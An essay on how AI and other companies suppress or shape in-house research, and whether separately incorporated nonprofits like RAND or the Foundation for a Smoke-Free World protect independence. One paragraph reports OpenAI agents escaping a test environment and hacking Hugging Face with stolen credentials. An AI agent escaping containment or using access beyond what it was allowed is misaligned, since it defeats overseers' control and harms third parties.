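Google already reviewed its scientists' papers for trade secrets, and in 2020 it introduced an extra check. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report, describes internal web pages on which Google told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

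Reuters found three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened. In the first, about recommendation systems such as YouTube's, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. A draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content, and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

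In the second paper, a passage about Google Translate's mistakes was softened. The third showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

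The third paper still reported its main technical result, and a company would understandably prefer that its engineers not give legal opinions in public. But the deleted passage was the part a regulator or a novelist would most want to read. The recommendation paper was changed more, and its final version would leave a reader with nearly the opposite impression from the earlier one.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Earlier that month, its senior vice president Jeff Dean had said its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. Three altered papers are few by comparison, though Reuters presumably didn't find every case. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, said that blocking sound research for reasons unrelated to its quality would be "a serious problem of censorship".

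By then Gebru had left Google. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI systems that imitate human language could disadvantage marginalised groups, and Google had ordered the authors not to publish it. Gebru said Google fired her for questioning the order. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought forward the date. The accounts differ partly because Gebru had set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Dean said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics process.

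The paper came out in 2021 anyway, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Some of its authors worked at the University of Washington, which had no reason to block publication. Google dismissed Mitchell that February, saying Mitchell had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell described trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

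### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's founders once spent three years trying to separate it from Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind had a reputation for open research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this was changing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

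Google DeepMind's new publication rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published because they contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models.

The main motive for secrecy seems to have been competition. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and published it in 2017, and OpenAI was among the companies that profited from it. After that experience, a company may reasonably want to keep its next major idea to itself. Keeping a training method secret doesn't mislead anyone about the product's safety or quality.

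However, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also described DeepMind holding back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* relays a reply on behalf of DeepMind that it does publish security research, under a responsible disclosure policy that gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first. That policy could explain a delay to the work on OpenAI's models, but not why DeepMind would withhold a study in which Gemini performed badly.

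If the scientists' account is right, the company used the same approval process to protect both its trade secrets and its reputation. A researcher whose paper is held up may not know which of these is the reason, and outsiders don't know that the paper exists.

### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to Briefly, a site that summarises news articles. His farewell message about an "advocacy arm" described a tension in the team's work, but the parts that became public did not identify a paper that OpenAI had blocked. Landymore, in *Closed Book*, takes the episode as evidence that OpenAI is keeping damaging research from the public, which may be right but goes beyond what Cunningham is known to have written.

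OpenAI pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover the uses and benefits of AI as well as its social effects. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued internally that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes". Kwon has a point, since a company that discovers it is putting people out of work should do more than write a paper about it. But if the company holds back each unwelcome finding until it has a response ready, the public will wait longest to learn about the hardest problems.

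The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is harder to judge. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni mishandled sensitive information, and that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account a week later, after the three had posted their letter.

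The security incident METR was investigating happened in July. ABC News reports that a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denies this and says its work requires "a high degree of trust", but it did not say exactly what the three had done wrong.

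Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI considers the evidence confidential. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Even if it was right on every point, the next employee who has to brief an outside evaluator will have to guess how much it is safe to say, and will probably say less. In their letter, the three researchers raised a similar worry, that what people had heard about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

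### What employees can see and change

The best reason for researchers to do this work inside a company, where they have so little protection, is that some of it is impossible anywhere else. Outsiders who want to know how people use AI can read the companies' own analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or use public collections of conversations, which over-represent casual use. Anthropic acknowledges both problems in its account of the spring pilot.

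The pilot shows that a contract doesn't give outside researchers all the access that a company's own staff have. Each outside group analysed about 250,000 conversations through a tool, Anthropic Insights. The researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question produces misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions many times over several weeks to avoid this. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review, so they tested their questions on a public dataset instead. Some questions that worked well on that dataset gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

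Employees can also study things that no usage dataset contains. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by AI agents and by the company's staff, and followed the output of the same employees as they adopted new tools. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An outside economist would need Anthropic's hiring, sales and software records to repeat the study.

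The other advantage is that a company can act on what it learns. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the team's findings lead to new tests and to changes in Claude's behaviour. An employee who finds that a chatbot encourages emotional dependence can tell the people who train the model, whereas a professor can publish a paper and hope that someone at the company reads it. Users may benefit from the employee's finding within weeks, even if the company never publishes it. But without publication, users won't learn what the problem was, and rival companies with the same problem won't learn how to fix it.

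A company that knows about a problem may still not disclose it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists internal research on Instagram, including a slide stating that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most of the other problems in the survey, girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped. The researchers had studied an important question using access that few outsiders had, but the public could debate their findings only because Haugen leaked them.

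The access argument is strong, but it supports letting researchers see the data, which doesn't require employing them. A company could give outsiders something close to an employee's access, as Anthropic has done with METR, which would remove some of the advantage of internal research.

### Unfavourable findings that companies published

Companies sometimes publish research that makes them look bad. It helps to ask who would be unhappy about a finding, because it can be bad news for the public without hurting the company.

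The study by Wilmers and colleagues, for example, found that Anthropic had been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. That is worrying for anyone hoping to start a career in software, although a growing company can hire more juniors even as their share falls. But the study also reported more code per person and more sales per sales representative, so an employer thinking of buying Claude could read it as an advertisement. Publishing it took some candour, but it was a fairly easy test of the Institute's freedom because the findings could also help sell the product.

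Anthropic has published a result from its alignment team that might put customers off. The team studies how to keep models honest and harmless. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), one of the reports on the team's *Alignment* page, describes cases in which Claude did things nobody had intended, both in tests and in the company's own use.

This was plainly unfavourable, and Anthropic published it under its own name. But Anthropic can try to fix this kind of flaw, and reporting it may win customers' trust, as Clark argued. A company has less reason to publish something it can't fix, such as a study showing that its customers get little for their money.

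In 2021, Twitter researchers published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a study of whether the platform's personalised feed favoured some politicians over others. Since 2016, Twitter had kept nearly two million active accounts on a chronological feed as an experiment, and the researchers compared these accounts with others that had the personalised feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. The researchers couldn't say why. Nobody outside Twitter could have run the experiment, and the company could easily have kept the result to itself.

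Part of the work came from a Twitter team set up to study the harms of the company's own algorithms. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off nearly the whole team while cutting about half its workforce. Twitter's previous managers had chosen to allow that kind of research and the new ones were not obliged to, so the team could have been cut even if the new owner was not punishing it for its findings.

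## Separate legal identity

If Twitter's research team had been a separate corporation, Twitter's new owner could not have laid it off. Twitter could still have stopped paying for the work and cut off the team's access to data, and the team might have closed within a year anyway. But its directors would have had some time to look for other funding, and it would have owned its unpublished papers.

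In the United States, a research institute usually gets its own legal identity by incorporating as a nonprofit. Its founders file articles of incorporation with a state, setting out the institute's purpose, and then ask the Internal Revenue Service to recognise it as a charity.

### What nonprofit incorporation provides

The new institute employs its own researchers, so it owns the copyright in their papers under the same rule that gives a company the copyright in its economists' papers. The institute also has its own bank account, and a new chief executive at the company can't divert the money in it to another department.

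It can also sign contracts, including one that gives it an enforceable right to publish. A company can't make such a contract with one of its own departments, because in law they are the same party.

Incorporating the institute separately also weakens the company's legal reason for checking drafts. Unlike an employee's writing, an institute economist's writing generally doesn't count against the company in court unless the institute was acting as the company's agent.

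The institute's directors owe their duties to the institute and its purpose. A director who also works for the AI company and votes to suppress a study to protect the company's sales is breaching the duty of loyalty. This would be hard to prove, because the director could say that shelving one paper saved a grant that paid for ten others. New America's president had a similar worry about funding for Lynn's colleagues. The state attorney general is usually the only outsider who can take directors to court over such a breach, and attorneys general tend to pursue missing money rather than suppressed research.

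A nonprofit can make a profit and pay reasonable salaries, but it has no shareholders to whom it can distribute the profit. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable purpose. So nobody can build up a business by producing studies that flatter clients and then sell it. The staff may still want to please a client to keep their jobs.

### Legal separation and control

Incorporation doesn't provide an income or access to the company's data, and it doesn't guarantee that the directors will be independent of the founder. Whoever sets up the nonprofit normally picks the first directors, and the articles can let a company appoint their successors. A nonprofit can also give a "member", which can be another corporation, the right to elect its board. American hospital groups often run their nonprofit hospitals this way.

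A company can therefore control an institute that it doesn't own. In California, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be people the charity itself pays or their close relatives. But directors paid by the funder don't count towards the 49%.

Legal separation without control by the former parent is possible, and RAND is the best-documented example.

### RAND's separation from Douglas Aircraft

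RAND, now one of the largest American think tanks, began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military problems in peacetime. In October 1945 he met Donald Douglas, the company's president, and two Douglas engineers to plan what became Project RAND (Hounshell, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, 1997). The first $10 million came from unspent war funds, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*.

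By March 1946 the project was running as a separate division of Douglas, under a contract with the Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force the following year. The contract required RAND to provide "independent objective analyses". A council of aircraft company executives governed the project. Douglas was an odd place for an independent adviser, since RAND studied which aircraft and missiles the Air Force would need and Douglas hoped to build them. In a talk from the mid-1950s, a RAND speaker explained the arrangement with Douglas as "a matter of expediency".

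Within two years RAND had more than 200 professional staff, and Douglas's managers had decided that RAND was bad for business. The Air Force bought aircraft from Douglas and took advice from a Douglas division, which looked like a conflict of interest. Hounshell reports that the managers thought this made aircraft contracts harder to win. An official who chose a Douglas bomber could expect awkward questions about who had recommended it. RAND's researchers also wanted to leave Douglas, because they felt out of place in a company mainly interested in its products.

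RAND's separation from Douglas Aircraft took most of 1948. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the Air Force's chief of staff approved the plan in February, RAND became a nonprofit corporation on 14 May, and Douglas transferred the contract to it on 1 November. The articles of incorporation committed RAND to "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes" that would serve the "public welfare and security" of the United States, according to RAND's *Our History*. That wording doesn't mention aircraft or the military, so it also covered the housing and health research that RAND took up two decades later.

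RAND also needed working capital, which incorporation didn't provide. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a loan from a private bank, which together came to $1 million, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. RAND soon put up its own building in Santa Monica. In 1952 Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could move into new fields. The two organizations were connected through Rowan Gaither, one of RAND's founders, who later became the foundation's president.

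RAND separated from Douglas fairly easily because Douglas wanted it to leave. The company lost a research division, but the Air Force had been paying for it, and Douglas could now bid for contracts without a conflict of interest. An AI company might let its researchers go for a similar reason, for instance if customers or regulators had stopped believing its in-house studies. It has much less reason to release a team whose results it wants to keep private.

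The 1948 separation made RAND independent of Douglas, which had managed it, but RAND still relied on the Air Force to pay for its research. In the wage study, one company has both roles, since it sells the product and pays the economists. Moving the economists into a separate corporation would stop the company from managing them, but they would still need its money, as RAND needed the Air Force's.

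### RAND and the Air Force

The Air Force supplied 95% of RAND's outside funding at the start and 68% in 1959, according to a 1966 history of RAND cited by Prasad and Schneider. In the 1950s, Air Force contracts made up 56% of RAND's work and other sponsors' contracts 7%. That left more than a third for research that RAND chose itself.

RAND paid for much of this research with the profits from its government contracts. It could not distribute those profits, whereas an ordinary company could have paid them to its shareholders. But most of the profit came from the Air Force, so RAND's freedom to pick its own topics depended on keeping its main client.

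The Air Force also influenced the rest of the research programme, though mostly by persuasion. It set up a group of senior officers who met RAND twice a year to discuss its work, and asked its own departments to list problems RAND might study. In the mid-1950s talk, the speaker recalled that the Air Force had wanted research on logistics, meaning how it stored and moved supplies. RAND had almost no expertise in this and suggested that the Air Force find someone else, but the Air Force made "such compelling arguments" that RAND gave in. It was hard to refuse a client that provided most of RAND's income. The work turned out well, and INFORMS credits RAND with an inventory model that got the Air Force better performance at much lower cost.

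Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, chaired RAND's trustees from 1961 to 1967. In an oral history interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), he could not recall the Air Force ever blocking a study that RAND proposed. But RAND generally discussed its ideas with the Air Force beforehand, and researchers may have learned not to propose some of them.

Stanton also thought that a group of very bright people would sooner or later offend the military. He wanted enough money in the bank to run RAND for a year "in case, God forbid", the government cut off its funding. To build this reserve, he had to ask the Pentagon to pay RAND a little extra for its work.

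RAND offended the Air Force more than once. The Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missile was inferior to its own bombers, but RAND found that Polaris was better. In another study, Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers and had helped to found RAND, resisted the study's recommendations. Wohlstetter bypassed him and took them to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted them.

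In 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Prasad and Schneider presume that these disputes were part of the reason, but the Air Force's own budget was also shrinking, so it might have frozen RAND's even without them.

RAND won the next dispute over money. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on outside advisers, and its secretary, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein in RAND. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy reported in April 1962 that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

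Collbohm could hardly have refused the Air Force as the head of a Douglas division, because Douglas would not have risked its aircraft contracts for its researchers. Incorporation gave RAND the right to refuse, but the refusal worked because the Air Force relied on RAND and could not easily replace it. Most AI companies could replace an outside economics institute fairly quickly, and some would go without one.

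### RAND's other clients

RAND was legally free to work for anyone, though the Air Force could object. In 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, hired several RAND researchers and made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, the Pentagon's comptroller. McNamara's office then paid for more and more research at RAND, and the comptroller's office also became a client.

Some of RAND's research for McNamara's office contradicted the Air Force's views. According to Hounshell, this alienated the Air Force from the institution it had created. The Air Force could not forbid RAND to take another client, but it began to make itself less dependent on RAND by building up its own staff for systems analysis, RAND's speciality, which compares the costs and effects of different weapons and strategies.

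Stanton wanted at least half of RAND's income to come from non-military projects, but Collbohm did not. In 1965 Collbohm declined a federal education official's request for RAND to study teaching methods. The trustees disagreed with him, and on 14 July 1966 they voted to end RAND's exclusive focus on military research. Collbohm announced his retirement that year, and Prasad and Schneider say the board pushed him out. Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand* reported the announcement and said he had put 95% of RAND's brainpower into military work.

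RAND's trustees did not need permission from Douglas or the Air Force to change its field of research or replace the president who opposed them. This is probably the best evidence that RAND's separate identity was real.

By 1972 almost half of RAND's projects were in social science. Spending on domestic research matched spending on national security research in the late 1970s. The military build-up of the 1980s then raised the national security share to roughly 80%, largely undoing RAND's diversification of its clients.

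New clients also exposed RAND to pressure from more groups. New York City hired RAND to help improve its police department, and RAND found that fewer than 5% of officers charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen received more than a reprimand. Prasad and Schneider report that pressure from the police unions forced RAND to retract its proposals. They argue that this experience and an earlier dispute, in which the Senate voted 88 to 2 to ban federal funding for studies of an American surrender, made RAND more cautious about what it published. They also argue that having more clients led to more administration and less original science, though they accept that RAND would have lost some of its early brilliance anyway.

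The Air Force is still a client. Under a later arrangement that RAND describes, an Air Force advisory group helps set research priorities, and a single multi-year contract gives the work some stability. The two institutions also draw on some of the same people. RAND (2026) announced in April that its new trustees included Victoria Coleman, a Berkeley professor and former Air Force chief scientist. Her appointment doesn't give the Air Force control of the board, and a body that studies air power needs trustees who understand it.

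### DeepMind's failed attempt to leave Google

DeepMind already had a separate legal identity when its founders tried to win independence from Google. After Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind remained a British limited company with its own directors and published accounts. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, ultimately owned it and could replace the directors. Other Alphabet companies supplied nearly all of its income. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and another Alphabet company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

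DeepMind's founders wanted to change who controlled the company because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that their proposals had included the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use. DeepMind had told its staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without Google's agreement. The Journal also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

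Google had much less reason to agree to a separation than Douglas did. RAND had cost Douglas nothing to run but threatened its main business, whereas Google had spent a great deal on DeepMind, whose research could improve Google's main products. DeepMind's founders also couldn't take their funding with them, because DeepMind had no outside client like the Air Force.

The founders were mainly worried about who would control a powerful technology, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Google was suppressing research at the time. The episode did affect who could set the rules later. An independent DeepMind could have written its own publication policy, although it might have chosen to keep its best ideas from competitors.

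### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit formally controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that had founded it became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It has its own assets, a charitable purpose, and more formal power over OpenAI than RAND ever had over the Air Force.

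But at the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. If the Foundation considered a grant for the wage study, most of the directors deciding would also be responsible for the product's success. A finding that cut OpenAI's sales could also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. The directors might still approve the grant, since their charitable duty could require them to put the public first, but they would have to set aside their role on the company's board to do so.

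Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classes the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, requires it to disclose each year what proportion of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. The policy's definition of a developer includes affiliated organisations "governed substantially by the same body or individuals", and it names the Foundation as an example. Transluce can still accept the Foundation's money, but must include it in the proportion it discloses.

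This is a sensible rule, because a grant from a charity isn't very different from a grant from a company if the same people approve both. But the definition depends on who governs an organisation, and one with separate governors can still rely on a single funder. RAND would have counted as separate from the Air Force even when the Air Force provided 95% of its outside funding. Its trustees came from industry, public life and the universities, and Stanton recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interviews that senior Air Force officers met them in special meetings, not at board meetings.

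### The wage study at a separate institute

Suppose the AI company moves its economists into a new nonprofit institute with a five-year grant, and they again find that the company's product lowers wages.

Incorporation makes the most difference to publication. Unless it has agreed otherwise, the institute owns its papers and can publish them without the company's permission. The company can block a paper only if the grant agreement gives it that right. Its lawyers will probably ask for it, and a new institute with a single funder will find it hard to refuse.

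The institute can also choose its own questions, but only if it can pay for the work. If the company won't fund a study of wages, the institute's economists can look for another sponsor, which they couldn't do as company employees.

The company may have to honour the five-year grant, but it still decides whether to offer another. If the study appears in the fourth year, the directors will be negotiating the next grant soon afterwards.

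The economists lose their logins the day they leave the company, and they need a new agreement to see which employers bought the product. Their old non-disclosure agreements still cover much of what they already know.

RAND had a similar problem in its early years, when its physicists could not get important data from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a monopoly on nuclear research. After 1950 the Commission developed closer ties with RAND's nuclear physics department, and access improved. The Commission also became the department's main funder, and tighter secrecy eventually cut the department off from the rest of RAND.

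Economists who move from the company to the institute keep their personal interests in the company. They still own any shares they held, and some may hope to return if the institute fails. The institute could make them sell the shares, but incorporation alone doesn't require this.

The economists now work for the institute, so only its directors and managers, not the company, can dismiss them or move them to another team. But if the company chose the directors, it may not need that power, because the directors could invite the company's lawyers to rewrite the draft. In law, this would be the institute's own decision.

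## Charters and boards

The charter determines whether the company can choose the institute's directors, how long they serve, what the institute may study and who can later change these rules.

| Clause | The economists' draft | The company's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To study the effects of artificial intelligence on work and pay | To study how artificial intelligence can make workers more productive |
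| Choosing and removing directors | The board elects new directors and can remove one only for misconduct | The company nominates all directors and can remove any of them without giving a reason |
| Terms | A single term of six years, with three of the nine seats falling vacant every two years | One year, renewable by the company |
| Seats for the funder | One seat of nine, with no vote on research or staff | Four seats of nine, with six votes needed for any major decision |
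| Amendments | Three-quarters of the directors, not counting the company's | A majority of the directors, with the company's written consent |
| Assets on closure | To a research charity that the directors choose | To a charity that the company chooses |

A nonprofit could lawfully adopt either draft, and both could begin with the same sentence promising independence.

Under the company's purpose clause, a director who votes against a study of falling wages can correctly say that the institute exists to study productivity. The director would not have that excuse under the economists' draft. A broader purpose, like the "public welfare and security" in RAND's articles, makes it easier for an institute to take up new subjects, but it is so loose that hardly any decision could breach it.

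If a board elects its own members, the company has no formal say in choosing directors once the first ones are in office. But directors whom the founder picked may choose successors like themselves. A university or scientific academy could fill some of the seats, though it may have company funding of its own. The power to remove directors matters at least as much as the power to appoint them. If the company can dismiss directors without giving a reason, it can influence how they handle the wage study without mentioning it to them.

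The length and timing of terms determine how quickly a board can change. Under the economists' draft, someone who controlled every new appointment would still need two rounds of vacancies to get a majority. That would take two to four years, and the wage study would be in print by then. Under the company's draft, the whole board could be gone within a year. Directors with a single term don't have to worry about reappointment, but the institute loses them just as they have become experienced.

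Funders often have seats on an institute's board, and company directors may know useful things about the product. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded with civil society groups and universities, explains in *Transparency and Governance* that its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. The company directors can't outvote the others, but they can presumably block a proposal if they vote together. The board approves the overall research framework and stays out of the findings of individual projects, which protects a study's conclusions better than the choice of questions. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the motor industry fund jointly, has a board that is independent of both.

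The amendment clause can be used to undo all the others. A protection's strength also depends on which document contains it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, has four governing documents. The bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) published in June rank them, with the trust agreement first and the bylaws last, and the higher document prevails in any conflict. A contrary clause in the trust agreement would therefore override a promise of independence in the bylaws.

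Closure terms matter even for a new institute because they affect how much the company loses by letting it fail. The remaining assets must go to charity, but a charity run by the company's executives could qualify. Those assets include unpublished papers, so the recipient might decide whether the wage study is ever published.

### Who can take a board to court

A charter is enforceable only if someone can sue directors who ignore it, and in the United States few people can. Who can sue varies by state. In California, a charity's directors and officers can sue over a breach of its charitable trust, and so can the attorney general and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets.

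A director is the person most likely to notice that the board has improperly shelved a study, but the other directors may be able to vote a dissenter off the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a foundation's board had not re-elected a director who was suing the others, and the California Supreme Court held that the director could continue the case. Such a suit may still fail, because courts generally defer to directors' decisions unless the directors acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest.

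A charity has no owners to oversee it, so the state attorney general does this on the public's behalf. Attorneys general can demand documents, ask a court to remove directors, or have a charity dissolved. They are unlikely to use these powers over a suppressed paper, but they do intervene in more serious cases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, obtained commitments from OpenAI before it restructured in 2025.

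State attorneys general have also acted against research bodies, though very late. The tobacco industry set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954. More than 40 years later, in the late 1990s, legal settlements forced it and two other industry-funded organisations to close because of their part in spreading misinformation, according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023). State attorneys general had brought much of the litigation.

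Donors usually can't sue over money they have already given away. In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that a foundation could not sue the University of Bridgeport over what happened to its scholarship gift after the university closed its nursing school. A donor can avoid this by reserving, in the gift agreement, a right to enforce its terms. At an AI research institute, the donor most likely to have lawyers write in such a right is the AI company, so the company the charter was meant to restrain may also be the outsider best placed to enforce it.

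Researchers and members of the public usually have no claim under the charter. They would have to show that the board violated a legal right of theirs, and a charity's work is supposed to benefit everyone without giving any one person a right to it. Some courts make exceptions for small groups with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable home, but a support worker whose wages have fallen would probably not qualify. Any rights a researcher has under an employment contract are separate.

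There is good reason to bar these lawsuits. If anyone could sue a charity for straying from its purpose, the charity could end up spending its donations on lawyers, and an AI company could use the same right to harass institutes that criticise it. Founders can partly solve the problem by making a university or professional association a legal member of the institute, with power to veto amendments and go to court. This works only if that body is willing to use its power.

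### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Bak-Coleman asks whether putting "a mere 501(c)(3)" (a US tax-exempt charity) between AI evaluators and the companies they evaluate removes any meaningful influence. The best-documented answer comes from the tobacco industry.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World opened in September 2017 as a separate nonprofit. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, had promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its president, Derek Yach, was a former senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO) who had been closely involved in developing the WHO's tobacco control treaty.

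On paper, the foundation had many of the protections a research institute could want. The World Economic Forum's *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a profile that gives the foundation's own account, lists an independent research agenda, ownership of its data, freedom to publish, and bylaws that barred PMI from influencing its spending. Two-thirds of the directors could amend the bylaws or the certificate of incorporation under a clause that did not require PMI's consent.

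The purpose clause, however, limited the foundation to research on "alternatives to cigarettes and other combustible products", on how to achieve a smoke-free world, and on tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to less dangerous products. PMI was launching such products itself. *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, on the Tobacco Tactics website run by University of Bath researchers, reports an objection from the McCabe Centre, an Australian group that works on cancer and the law. The centre said this purpose left no room for work on stopping people from taking up smoking, or on helping them quit without a replacement product.

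The directors could validly have changed the foundation's purpose by a two-thirds vote, but the pledge agreement required PMI to keep paying only if the foundation kept that purpose and worked exclusively within it. A vote to study cigarette taxes instead could have cost the foundation whatever remained of $960 million. PMI didn't need a seat on the board, because its funding contract gave the directors such a strong reason to leave the charter as it was.

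PMI also influenced how the foundation was set up. In *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone analysed the governing documents and found "multiple loopholes", particularly over conflicts of interest. Among other things, they wanted to see PMI's internal business case for the pledge and a conflict-of-interest policy that nobody could waive. But they also objected that the foundation's purpose and leader came out of a private negotiation that PMI had paid for, and concluded that the foundation could not be regarded as independent. Yach appointed the directors, who each received $50,000 a year, according to *Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation.

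An institute can recover from a bad start, as RAND did when its trustees eventually changed its field of research and replaced its president. But the trustees had not signed a contract that let their main funder stop paying if they made such changes.

Yach defended the foundation as a separate legal entity with independent governance and strict protections against conflicts. He also described PMI's involvement "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest", because both sides wanted to reduce tobacco's harm to health. This argument has some merit, since a smoker who switches to a less harmful PMI product may live longer and PMI keeps a customer. But the two interests conflict when a smoker could give up nicotine altogether, and the foundation's purpose clause favoured research on which the interests coincided.

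In September 2020 the foundation published an amended pledge agreement. It changed the description of the foundation from "free from influence" by PMI to "free from improper influence", and added a sentence stating that the foundation could exchange information with PMI to advance its purpose. Legg and colleagues take these changes as a sign that PMI was exerting influence and had reserved the right to do so. The wording alone doesn't prove this, since any grantee has to talk to its funder. But it did weaken the promise, because anyone complaining about a conversation with PMI would now have to show that it was improper.

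The same amendment cut PMI's payments to $45 million in each of 2020 and 2021 and $35 million a year after that, which took more than $400 million off the original pledge. In the same month, the foundation's website showed that it had lost 14 people, about 38% of its staff, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People*. There is no sign that PMI was punishing the foundation for an unwelcome finding. But the episode does show that a 12-year pledge provides little security if the recipient will agree to a smaller one in the third year.

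#### The foundation's research and the WHO's response

Legg and colleagues followed the foundation from 2017 to 2021, collecting more than 700 documents and other items. They compared its work with a list of methods that tobacco, drug, food and other companies have used to influence science. The foundation's research included all seven kinds of "safe" research on the list, such as studies that treat industry products as the solution or look for the causes of smoking in individual smokers.

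The study has no comparison group, and some of these categories would include honest work. A researcher who sincerely believes that e-cigarettes save lives will publish papers that treat an industry product as a solution, and a foundation whose purpose is harm reduction will fund research on harm reduction. So the research may match PMI's interests more because of the purpose clause than because anyone interfered with results.

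The evidence about publishing is harder to dismiss. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the WHO's tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation, which the journal did not declare. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine papers because of "credible concerns" about the editorial process. On another platform, authors invite their own reviewers. The foundation invited one of its grantees, who gave a wholly favourable review without disclosing the connection, while the other reviewer asked for several revisions.

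The WHO had rejected the foundation from the beginning, advising governments in 2017 not to work with the foundation or accept its money. It agreed that harm reduction raised unanswered questions, but held that tobacco companies should not fund the research to answer them. *Public health round-up* records that the WHO's director-general refused the foundation's 2019 proposal to work together. The WHO objected to the source of the money, so better bylaws would not have met its objection.

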